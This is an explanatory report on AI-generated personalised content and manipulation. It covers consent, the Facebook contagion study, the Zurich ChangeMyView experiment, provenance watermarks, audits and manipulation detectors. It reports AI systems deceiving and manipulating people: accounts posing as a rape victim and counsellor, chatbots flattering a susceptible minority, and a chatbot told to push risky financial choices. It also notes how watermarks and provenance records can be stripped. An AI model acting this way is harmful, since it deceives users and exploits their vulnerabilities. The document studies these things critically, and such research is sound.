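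Mehta and Buntain found the same order with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL. They tested both on 1,642 of the original prompts. They had sent 3,000 to OpenAI's model, but it returned no picture for nearly half, mostly because of content rules about named people and protected material.

The programs' mistakes could account for some of the effect. On ordinary photographs, the picture-labelling program wrongly detected any given emotion less than 20% of the time, which alone would not explain a rate of 40%. But it had no neutral category, so it had to assign an emotion to every picture. Emotion was harder to judge in the prompts. "A skeleton king in a ruined cathedral" expresses no fear, yet a faithful picture of it would look frightening. Across all the pairs, the correlation between fear in the prompt and fear in the picture was only 0.06, which suggests that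 the two programs were measuring somewhat different things.

A fairer test would ask people to read each prompt and rate how frightening they expect the picture to be, then see the picture and rate how frightening it is. Mehta and Buntain did not test their explanation that frightening pictures are too common in the training data, and they did not study any generator trained on viewers' reactions.

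### What outsiders cannot see

The flattering update became public because ordinary users noticed it within days. They had all received the same model and could compare screenshots. A system that flattered only the 2% of users who responded to flattery, like the chatbot in the simulations, would produce far fewer screenshots, and other people who tried to reproduce them would see nothing unusual.

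Suppose two people ask ChatGPT about dinner. One sees an ad that says "Fresh groceries delivered" and the other sees "Groceries for quick weeknight dinners". The system may have responded to differences in their questions or interests. It may have been running a random test, or the advertiser may have switched off automatic rewriting in one of two campaigns. A researcher with both screenshots cannot tell which explanation is right, and the advertiser may not be able to either, because it cannot preview every version. Only the operator can record all the versions, the data used for each one and what people did next.

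The operator also knows what it rewards. X published part of its ranking code, and engineers at Meta and Kuaishou have described their reward models in some detail, but these disclosures cover particular systems at particular times. A company can change a weight the following week without changing anything a user would recognise.

Companies' internal tests are the most useful records and the hardest to obtain. Amazon could compare households that received tailored television ads with those that received the basic version, and OpenAI could run the same kind of comparison for its rewritten headlines. If they have done so, they know how much the tailoring changes what people buy, and could check whether buyers later return the goods or regret the purchase. Ad archives can show some of the messages, but not these comparisons.

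## Consent: theory, surveys and disputed experiments

An operator accused of manipulating users can answer that they agreed to it, since almost everyone who sees a tailored ad has at some point accepted terms that mention personalisation. Whether accepting those terms amounts to consent depends on what users knew and what alternatives they had. Generative models complicate both questions because the content doesn't exist yet when users agree.

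### Agreeing to content that does not exist yet

In medicine and research, valid consent usually requires that people have the relevant information, understand it, decide without undue pressure, agree to something specific and can withdraw later. Suppose the lonely man in the earlier example ticked a box marked "personalised ads" when he installed his video app.

Nobody knew in advance that there would be a ninth version of the phone ad, but that alone doesn't invalidate the man's consent. A surgeon can't predict every cut, but she can explain the aim, the likely outcomes and the main risks. The operator could similarly have told the man that software would make new ads, test them on him and keep whatever held him longest. But professional standards limit what a surgeon will do, whereas a generator rewarded for watch time will use any appeal its filters let through. The operator would have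 to rule out some appeals before it could describe the risks honestly.

Researchers can ask a few questions to check that people understand what they are agreeing to. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on chatbots with hidden incentives, included a short consent check before the conversation. An app could do the same, but some people would give up during sign-up, so the company has a reason not to.

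Users are under pressure to consent if refusing means losing the app where their friends post. A generative model adds another difficulty because it can also produce the consent request. An operator could tailor the request's wording, picture and timing to each user and reward the model whenever the user pressed "Accept". The user's agreement would then be a reaction the system was trained to produce, so it could not authorise that system. Operators should therefore exclude consent requests from the optimisation.

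Withdrawing consent is hard because deleting the man's data does not remove what a model has already learned from his reactions, and because the system may have changed what he wants. In the toy case of content A and content B, a user who has learned to like B doesn't want to leave, but this doesn't show that she would have agreed to the change beforehand. An operator could switch off tailoring for a month and then ask for consent again, but this would help only if the change wore off.

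Specific consent is difficult because "personalised ads" covers four things that a person might accept or refuse separately:

- the use of their data, such as purchases or chats
- the tailoring of content to them
- the target reaction, such as buying, staying longer or calming down
- experiments on them to find out what produces that reaction

A shopper may be happy to share her shoe size and see ads for shoes that fit, yet object to a company working out what time of day she is too tired to resist them. In a closed loop, the operator cannot offer tailoring without experimenting on users, so if a man is shown eight ads that fail to hold his attention, each of those ads was an experiment on him.

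### Asking to be influenced

If manipulation has to be hidden, as Susser and colleagues think, full consent to a particular trick would stop it from being manipulation. But people often agree to a kind of influence without knowing the details, as when they go to see a magician. If manipulation can be open, as Klenk thinks, people could consent to being manipulated even by a trick they fully understood.

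The difficult cases involve people who agree to the goal but not to the method. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client about their body. Suppose a woman asks an app to get her to run, and it finds by trial and error that showing her unflattering pictures of herself works best. She wanted the target reaction, and she may run more. But her request covers only methods she would have accepted if the app had described them, so the app should offer a choice of methods and show her which ones it has used.

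She might also ask the app to ignore her when she wants to give up at six in the morning. This conflicts with the condition that people can always withdraw. A reasonable compromise would be to let her cancel at any time, with effect from the next day. Someone who asks for calming videos needs no such arrangement, because nothing is lost if he turns them off.

Users can also choose features of the content without specifying a reaction. For *News Customization with AI* (2025), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues built a news app that lets users set how complex or opinionated an article is, while the event it reports stays the same. Users can see the settings they chose and check whether the article matches them.

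### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In January 2012 Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether friends' emotions affect what people write, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Depending on the user, each targeted post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the feed loaded, but it remained visible on the friend's own page. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

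The effects were tiny. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest effect amounted to about one fewer positive word for every five people.

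It is uncertain whether anyone's feelings changed. HIIG's *All the world's a laboratory* notes that researchers had originally tested the word-counting software on diaries and other long, personal texts, not short status updates. Counting words can misclassify a phrase like "not happy" because it contains a positive word. People may also match their friends' tone without sharing their mood.

The three authors argued that they had informed consent because software counted the words in posts without any researcher reading them, which was consistent with the Data Use Policy that all users accept when they join. At most, this argument covers the use of data. A person who lets software read her posts has not agreed to miss her friends' good news so that a company can measure the effect on her. Even the claim about data was weak, since Vincent (2014), in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user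 agreement 4 months after experiments began*, reported that the policy did not mention research at the time. Facebook replied that the policy gave it permission whether or not it used that word.

Two of the authors had worked on the study at Cornell University, whose ethics board decided that its rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook didn't have to follow the American rules on human research. *Facebook Announces Reforms To Its Research Policies* (2014) reports that the law professor James Grimmelmann asked the journal, *PNAS*, to retract the paper. The journal instead published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that the data collection may not have fully met the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

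Kramer (2014), in *Facebook fights back with official response to 'emotional' study*, explained that the team wanted to test the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. The team was also concerned that negative posts might drive people away from Facebook. He apologised for any anxiety and conceded that the benefits of the research may not have justified it.

Some experts were less troubled. In MIT Technology Review (2014), the computer scientist Lorrie Cranor pointed out that advertising and the media try to manipulate people's emotions all the time. But people know that an ad is meant to influence them, whereas these users had no reason to suspect that Facebook had withheld their friends' posts. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci worried more about the unpublished tests that Facebook ran every day. The bioethicist Eric Meslin warned in Relias Media's *Special Report*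 that attacking Facebook could make such research more secretive.

In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer (2014) announced that a panel of senior staff would more closely review studies on emotions and other deeply personal subjects. He also admitted that Facebook should have considered ways to answer its research question without an experiment. Fox News reported that there would be no external review.

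### AI commenters on ChangeMyView

The second case involved AI-generated content and tailoring to individual users. ChangeMyView is a Reddit community of nearly four million people. A member posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the member awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that seemed to belong to people.

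Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on replies that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 candidates for each post, another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament, and an account usually posted it about fifteen minutes later.

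The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. After leaving out posts that their authors had since deleted, the researchers had 478 to analyse:

| Reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Trained on winning replies | 9.0% |
| Human members' replies | 2.7% |

Personalisation added 1.2 percentage points to the generic rate. If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error for this difference is about plus or minus eight points, so the experiment doesn't show whether tailoring helped. The comparison with people is more striking, but the human figure is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, including those who replied carelessly.

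The AI also had an advantage over honest members because it made up experiences. Its accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some personal identity or experience. It also reports "identity targeting" in 46.1%, but this label covers any mention of a group, such as teenagers or American tourists, so it does not measure tailoring to the reader. The public archive does not record which comments were personalised, so outsiders can't check how much of the success came from false stories.

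The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They argued that people come to ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their views, that labelling the comments as AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the community's ban on undisclosed AI. They had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless.

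The first argument is their best, because members had asked for the target reaction. But they had asked for it from people, and nobody had agreed to the profiling, the tailoring or the experiment. Someone who changes her mind because of a survivor's story relies on it as evidence, and here the stories were false. 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the prompt for the profiling model even stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data.

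In their announcement to members, the moderators also objected that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values, which the ethics committee had reviewed, to personalised ones without going back to the committee (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*). In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell feared for the community, since members might no longer trust that they were talking to people.

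Ethics committees sometimes allow research without consent. The bioethicist Samia Hurst set out the usual conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The study must pose no more risk than daily life, be the only way to answer the question, and produce knowledge valuable enough to justify it. Researchers must tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research inside a community also needs permission from whoever looks after it. The Zurich team never asked the moderators, who would have refused. Hurst thought the fake trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admitted she might not have foreseen this as a reviewer.

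The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in 2024. It advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university considers the researchers responsible because, it says, the lead researcher started the experiment only after leaving in September 2024. The committee nevertheless issued the principal investigator with a formal warning. At first, the committee defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal.

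Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before future experiments.

Later studies weaken the claim that such research has to be secret. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, participants agreed in advance that they might encounter persuasive information, and a monitoring system alerted the team to unsafe exchanges. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that the researchers were withholding some details, which they learned at the end. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*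 (2026) warned participants that they might read inaccurate information and corrected the false claims before they left the study. These designs let people refuse to take part, but they lose some realism because forewarned volunteers may be more guarded than ordinary users.

### What people say they accept

Surveys show what people are likely to object to, though they can't replace individual consent. For *Americans Reject Tailored Advertising* (2009), Joseph Turow and colleagues asked 1,000 American internet users by telephone whether they wanted websites to show them ads tailored to their interests, and 66% said no. Once the interviewers described common ways of collecting the data, such as following people across websites, between 73% and 86% rejected tailored ads, depending on the method. A survey that mentions only the benefit will therefore find more support than one that also explains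 how tailoring works.

Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online* (2021). They surveyed about 1,000 people each in Germany, Great Britain and the United States, with samples chosen to represent each country. Between 64% and 75% of respondents rated personalised services more acceptable than collecting the data those services need. People in all three countries objected to personalised political campaigning, whatever their politics. Neither survey covered media that a system generates for one person, or experiments to find out what moves that person.

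People often behave as if they cared less about privacy than they say. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker describe an experiment in which MIT students could get free pizza by giving their friends' email addresses. Many did, including some who had said privacy mattered to them. The students were weighing a pizza now against a vague and distant risk that fell mostly on their friends, so their choice may not reveal what they really want, although a company might conclude that it does.

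The news experiments by Chopra and colleagues suggest that such gaps depend partly on what a product lets people do. Users who could customise articles were more satisfied, and the news they read matched their stated preferences better than what other users read. Most kept choosing less opinionated, more factual articles, but a significant minority wanted news that fitted their politics. Clicks are poor evidence of consent, because an operator that looked only at what people read before they had these controls would have misjudged what they wanted.

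### European data law and Meta's AI chats

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Companies can process some data without consent on other grounds, such as a legitimate interest, but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not use that ground to personalise ads on Facebook. The court also said that users must be able to refuse without giving up the whole service, though the company may charge an appropriate fee for an alternative if necessary. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate competition law because it made users choose between paying and accepting personalised ads, without offering an equivalent service that used less data.

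The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The court ruled in 2022 that these rules also cover information that reveals such facts indirectly. The GDPR does not list emotions as sensitive data. If a system infers from a man's viewing that he is depressed, that is probably health data. If it infers only that he is lonely that evening, that may be ordinary personal data, even though an advertiser could exploit either. This question does not arise for the phone company's system, because it records only which videos held his attention.

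Meta's use of AI chats shows how these rules affect a product. In October 2025 the company announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to personalise posts and ads. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta promised not to use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to choose ads. Users could adjust their ad settings, but they could keep their chats out of the system altogether only by not using the assistant. At launch, the change did not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

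Meta notified users in advance, but a notice followed by continued use is not consent under the GDPR. The list of excluded topics closely follows the GDPR's list of sensitive data, and neither covers a woman asking how to tell her children about a divorce or how to get through a weekend alone. People tell a chatbot such things to get help, so they may not expect what they say to affect their ads.

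The GDPR mainly governs data use and tailoring, the first two of the four things a person might accept. It affects the target reaction only indirectly, by requiring companies to state why they process data. A stated purpose such as "to show you relevant ads" satisfies most readers without revealing that the system maximises seconds watched. Consent to data use also gives people very little protection against aggregate optimisation, which needs no data about the viewer.

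### Children and people in the pictures

Children may not understand that an ad is adapting to them, and a parent who consents for them cannot see what the system will generate. Under the GDPR, online services that rely on consent need a parent's authorisation for children below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, regardless of consent. This ban is easier to apply than parental consent, but it covers only ads and does not stop a feed from generating videos tailored to a fourteen-year-old's watch time.

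Other people's consent matters when they appear in the content. Facebook's "Sponsored Stories", launched in 2011, took the names and photographs of users who had "liked" a brand and put them in ads shown to their friends. The company settled a class action over the practice for $20 million. *Meta's new AI option allows remixes of public IG posts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Image lets users tag other people's Instagram profiles and bring their public pictures into new images. An advertiser with a similar tool could go much further than Sponsored Stories and show a man his sister enjoying a holiday she never took. He might agree to tailored ads, but his consent could not cover her. She let people look at her photographs by making them public, but that doesn't imply she would let anyone use her face to sell him something.

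The same applies to written posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who retracted a paper based on Reddit posts after the community they had studied complained. It also cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies that used Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Operators that train generators on public posts have even less contact with the people who wrote them than researchers do.

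### Alternatives to one large checkbox

An operator could ask for separate consent to using data, tailoring content, targeting particular reactions and running experiments, and keep each off by default. A useful request would be concrete, such as "May we make several versions of an ad and test which one keeps you watching?" Many people would refuse, so companies have little reason to ask unless the law requires it. People would also tire of answering these questions in every app. A phone could store one set of answers and share them with each app, but somebody would still have to check that operators respected them.

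Keeping user models on people's own devices would reduce how much data operators hold. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that watches what someone does on a computer and records its inferences, each with a confidence score. For example, it may infer from a wedding invitation on the screen that the user needs to rent a suit. Users can read, correct and delete these inferences, and applications need permission to use them. A separate step tries to filter out information that the user would not expect the system to record.

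In a test, 18 people rated the statements as 76% accurate on average, and those with the highest confidence as 100% accurate. Another five people used an assistant based on the model for five days, and two asked to keep it. The design allows everything to run on the user's device, but the researchers' version used a large language model on secure servers. The screen also shows messages from friends and colleagues, who have not consented.

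Keeping a user's profile on his phone does not prevent manipulation. If he is lonely, an ad generator on the phone could read the profile, exploit his loneliness and send the company only a record that he watched the ad to the end. Storing the profile locally would protect him only if the software served his goals, for example by rejecting ads that rely on appeals he has ruled out.

Contextual ads need no user profile because they match the page someone is reading. The University of Kansas' *Effective advertising without spying* summarises four experiments in which Vaibhav Diwanji tested AI-selected contextual ads with more than 1,000 people in total. People responded better to animated ads, ads placed within an article and ads that seemed to fit its content. The experiments compared different kinds of contextual ad, so they do not show whether contextual ads work as well as ads based on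 personal data.

Matching ads to context also protects privacy less in a chatbot than on a web page. An article about running shoes attracts thousands of readers and reveals little about any of them. But if someone tells a chatbot why he can't sleep, an ad written to fit that conversation could be more personal than anything based on his purchase history.

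## Detecting tailored and manipulative content

Consent to tailoring means little if nobody can check what the operator does with it. An outsider checking an ad would need to ask separately whether AI made it, whether a system tailored it to the person who saw it, and whether it manipulates that person. A copywriter can write a manipulative slogan without AI and show it to everyone, and a generative model can tailor an honest price comparison to one shopper. The most developed detection methods trace AI content, but they reveal little about tailoring or manipulation.

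### Watermarks and signed records

A *provenance mark* is a watermark or signed record that carries information about how a piece of media was made. Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, was on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to PPC Land. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains the version for pictures. After a generator finishes a picture, a neural network called an encoder slightly changes the picture's pixels in a pattern people can hardly see. Another network, the decoder, later estimates whether a picture contains the pattern. The watermark can also carry a short hidden message.

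Every watermark detector misses some marks and raises some false alarms. Gowal and colleagues set several detectors to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, then tested them on marked pictures after common edits. The SynthID version that Google offers to partners missed the fewest. Even at that setting, a detector would flag about 1,000 of every million unmarked pictures. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) found that the false-alarm rate varies with the type of content.

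Text is harder to mark. According to the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), paraphrasing can defeat any text watermark, and detectors do worse on short texts. A five-word ad headline contains very little text for them to analyze.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed records. The software that makes a picture attaches a list of statements, such as which tool made it and when. It also computes a hash, a short code that depends on the file's contents, and signs everything with a secret key. Anyone can check whether the statements or the protected parts of the file have changed since signing. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that the standard provides no guarantee beyond this and was not designed to establish that content is authentic.

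### After a screenshot or an upload

A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't contain the signed record. Platforms can also remove the record when they compress or resize an upload. A service can recover the record by reading an identifying code from a watermark, or by computing a *fingerprint* from the picture's appearance and looking it up in a registry.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested openly available versions of watermarking and fingerprinting. They altered pictures, for example by compressing, cropping or rotating them. At least one method succeeded for 69% of the altered copies, so nearly a third had no link to their history.

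Fingerprints also have a problem with scale. If each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match, then a lookup in a registry of *N* items produces on average

expected false matches = *N* × *p*

Kazempourradi and colleagues used a *p* of one in ten million, which means one false match per hundred lookups in their registry of about 99,000 pictures, but would mean ten per lookup in a registry of 100 million versions of an ad. They also found that near-copies in a product catalogue caused most of the false matches. A personalised campaign consists largely of near-copies, so a lookup could easily return the record of a version that somebody else saw.

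Platforms often fail to use the marks that do survive. For an audit in March 2026, the news site Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Some failures began with the generator, as Meta's did not seem to attach C2PA records. YouTube has since started to detect and label photorealistic AI videos automatically, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*.

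In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detection tools from 13 companies with AI generators. Seven companies did not appear to have one. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

Marking of AI-generated content is becoming more widespread. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* reported OpenAI's May 2026 announcement that it would put both C2PA records and SynthID watermarks on its images. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public detector that covers content from Google and partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA. But an operator can still use a generator that adds no marks, or remove the signed C2PA record before posting. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that to deter removal, checkers would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, which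 would be fair only if ordinary photographs carried records too.

### What the record leaves out

Suppose the ninth version of the phone company's ad keeps its signed record. Under C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), the record would include the generator's name, the time of creation and a statement that AI made the video. The records of the eight failed versions would contain the same information except for the time and the codes that tie each record to its file.

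The company could also include the prompt, which might mention a woman hoping that someone will ring, but a reader still would not learn that the system chose her because she held one man's attention. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a valid signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

The time of creation is a small clue, because a video made half a second before it was shown was probably made for that showing. The standard also allows custom fields, so an operator could record the reaction it was targeting and the data it used. The signature would prove that the operator made these statements, but not that they were true.

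### Comparing what different people see

Nobody can tell from a single ad whether it is tailored, because that depends on what the system would have shown someone else. If a fifth of viewers are lonely and an ad about loneliness goes to a million people at random, it will seem uncannily personal to about 200,000 of them. A tailored ad can also look generic, for example when the system leaves out the price for someone it predicts won't care about it.

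Researchers can make the comparison with scripted test accounts, often called sock puppets. *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (Habib and Nithyanand, 2025) describes an audit with 560 of them. Each account watched a starting video and then repeatedly picked another from YouTube's "Up Next" list. Some accounts always picked the video whose transcript contained the most angry language. Others looked for grievance, talk of "us" and "them", or negative or positive sentiment. One set followed a meaningless preference, picking videos by how often the letter *h* appeared, and a control set picked at random.

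Among accounts that started with a news video, those that looked for anger received recommendations that scored 138% higher for anger than the control accounts' did. For accounts that started with a fitness video, the difference was 271%. The preference for the letter *h* produced differences of only 20% to 32%, most of them not statistically significant.

But the anger-seeking accounts were also watching angrier videos, and YouTube bases its suggestions partly on the current video. Habib and Nithyanand therefore requested suggestions for the same videos without signing in, so that YouTube had no viewing history to use. These suggestions were usually slightly closer to the assigned preference than those that used the account's history, which scored 6% to 9% lower for anger. Most of the large difference therefore came from the current video.

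All the accounts also requested suggestions for the same set of videos, to isolate the effect of their histories. For news videos, the anger-seeking accounts' suggestions scored 14% higher for anger than the control accounts'. The differences were 6% for gaming videos and 7% for randomly chosen videos, and neither was statistically significant. YouTube did respond to the accounts' histories, but the effect was much smaller than the figure of 138%.

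The audit is a useful precedent, although the preprint is unfinished and still has "XX" in place of some numbers. Its word counts can also misclassify a calm report about angry people as an angry video. The audit studied which existing videos YouTube selected, whereas an audit of generated ads would have to keep the product, time and surrounding content the same and vary only the information the system has about the viewer.

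### A permutation test

To run such an audit on the phone company, researchers could create ten accounts with the same age, location and daily schedule. They would linger on videos about living alone with five randomly chosen accounts, and on cooking videos with the other five. Suppose each account receives 20 of the company's ads over two weeks. People who don't know which account received which ad would then count how many address the viewer as someone who is lonely.

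| Accounts lingered on | Lonely ads per account (out of 20) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Living alone | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 7 |
| Cooking | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4 |

The averages differ by three ads. If the system ignored what the accounts watched, each account would have received the same ads in either group, and the difference would come from the luck of the draw. There are 252 ways to divide ten accounts into two groups of five. The researchers calculate the difference for every one of them. In five divisions, the first group leads by at least three ads, and in another five the second group does. The probability of a difference this large by chance is therefore

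*p* = 10 / 252 ≈ 0.04

This is a *permutation test*. It needs no assumptions about how the counts are distributed, but the researchers must have assigned the accounts at random. They should also choose the feature in advance, because if they tested 20 unrelated features, they could still expect about one p-value below 0.05 even if the system ignored the viewing history.

A low *p* would show that viewing history affected the ads, but the system might still be choosing from a stock of finished ads or treating all five accounts as one segment. To test for individual tailoring, the researchers could give each detailed history to two accounts. If the ads shown to those two accounts were more alike than the ads shown to other accounts in the same group, the system would be using more than group membership. A closed loop complicates this test because it experiments on each account separately, and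 may end up showing different ads to accounts that started with identical histories.

Test accounts can also miss rare targets. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot harmed the 2% of users who responded well to harmful replies. If researchers copied the profiles of 50 randomly chosen people, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none belonged to that group. An account that imitates a vulnerable person's profile must also imitate the person's reactions, or the system will learn that the appeal doesn't work on that account.

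### Donated data and platform logs

Real users have the long histories and reactions that test accounts lack. In a data donation study, volunteers install a browser extension that records the ads they see, or request their data from the platform and give it to the researchers. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the researchers don't assign their traits at random. If lonely volunteers see more sentimental ads, the cause could be their age or the time of day they watch, rather than their loneliness.

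Platforms can obstruct this work. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political ads they saw. The company said it was protecting users' privacy.

The operator's logs would settle many of these questions if they contained the right information. *WATCHLENS* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an open-source platform for video recommender experiments, which illustrates what to record. Whenever someone plays, pauses or finishes a video, the platform stores which recommendation method suggested it and the video's position in the list. Reconstructing these details later is risky because the list may have changed.

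In a trial with 30 students, Kim and Lee used these records to compare two ways of recommending the next video. Students watched for a median of 1,079 seconds per session when the suggestions resembled the current video, and 700 seconds when the suggestions were varied. For a generator, the log would also have to include the finished item, the personal data the system used, and the version of the reward model.

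### Archives of ads that appear once

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep each ad in a public archive until a year after it last appears. Each entry must include the ad's content, the advertiser, who paid, the dates, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. The archive works reasonably well for campaigns made up of a few ads that many people see.

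If a platform generated a new ad for each of 100 million showings, the archive would gain 100 million entries, each seen by one person, and nobody could read them all. The law also forbids platforms from including viewers' personal data in the archive. A personalised ad may contain the viewer's name or reveal their worries, so closer tailoring makes an ad harder to publish. The archive also does not have to include the reaction that the system was trying to produce.

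For ads assembled from ready-made parts, like Amazon's, a platform could archive every part and the rules for combining them. For generated ads, it could publish a random sample of showings, with names and faces removed. If one showing in 1,000 used an appeal that a regulator would object to, a sample of 5,000 would contain five such showings on average, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%. Someone independent of the platform would have to draw the sample.

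Even the existing ad archives are incomplete. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because entries in its archive lacked information such as the ad's content and who paid for it.

### Recognising manipulation

Detecting manipulation is harder because people disagree about what it is. Researchers usually give annotators a list of tactics, such as flattery, guilt or false urgency, and ask them to mark examples. In ChatbotManip, a 2025 dataset, annotators found manipulation in about 84% of the conversations in which researchers had told a chatbot to manipulate. Classifiers detected some of it, but the researchers did not consider them reliable enough for real oversight.

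Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, report a particularly discouraging result. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 chatbot replies, and a language model labelled the same replies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The κ between the two people was only 0.35 to 0.49, and between the language model and the people it was 0.01 to 0.11. If each judge marked half of the replies as manipulative, chance would produce 50% agreement. A κ of 0.4 would then mean agreement on 70% of replies, and a κ of 0.1 would mean agreement on 55%.

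Some benchmarks nevertheless rely on language models as judges. DarkBench, from 2025, uses 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of undesirable behaviour from chatbots. The judges found such behaviour in 48% of cases on average, but the categories include favouring the developer's own products and pretending to be human, so the figure isn't a rate of manipulation. Each test is also a single exchange, so the chatbot can't adapt to someone over time.

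AI companies' evaluations have often measured persuasive power instead. In early 2025 OpenAI compared its models' arguments with human replies from ChangeMyView and found that its best models were more persuasive about 80% to 90% of the time. An honest argument and a deceptive one can get the same score on such a test. The companies also disagree about how to treat the risk. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities in its main safety framework and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

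Standard tests can also miss manipulation that affects only a few susceptible users, as they did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

### A chatbot with its tactics on display

Smith and colleagues had a manipulative chatbot identify its own tactics, so they didn't need a classifier. They told the chatbot, which was based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to steer people towards a harmful goal, such as taking big risks with their savings. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which of 17 tactics to use, if any, and which hidden incentive the reply would serve.

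Their interface, DISARM, shows this plan to the user. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags under its replies then identify emotional, cognitive or social pressure. The user can open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the incentive behind it. A summary counts the tactics used across the whole conversation.

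The researchers randomly assigned 488 people to use the chatbot with or without DISARM. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. After adjusting for the topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

This is strong evidence that people can resist a manipulative chatbot when they receive accurate, specific information about it. However, the experiment can't show which part of the interface helped, and the opening notice alone may have produced much of the effect. The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so a warning that made people distrust all advice would have produced the same result. A real detector would sometimes put that warning on good advice.

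People with DISARM carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Many seem to have discounted the advice without arguing.

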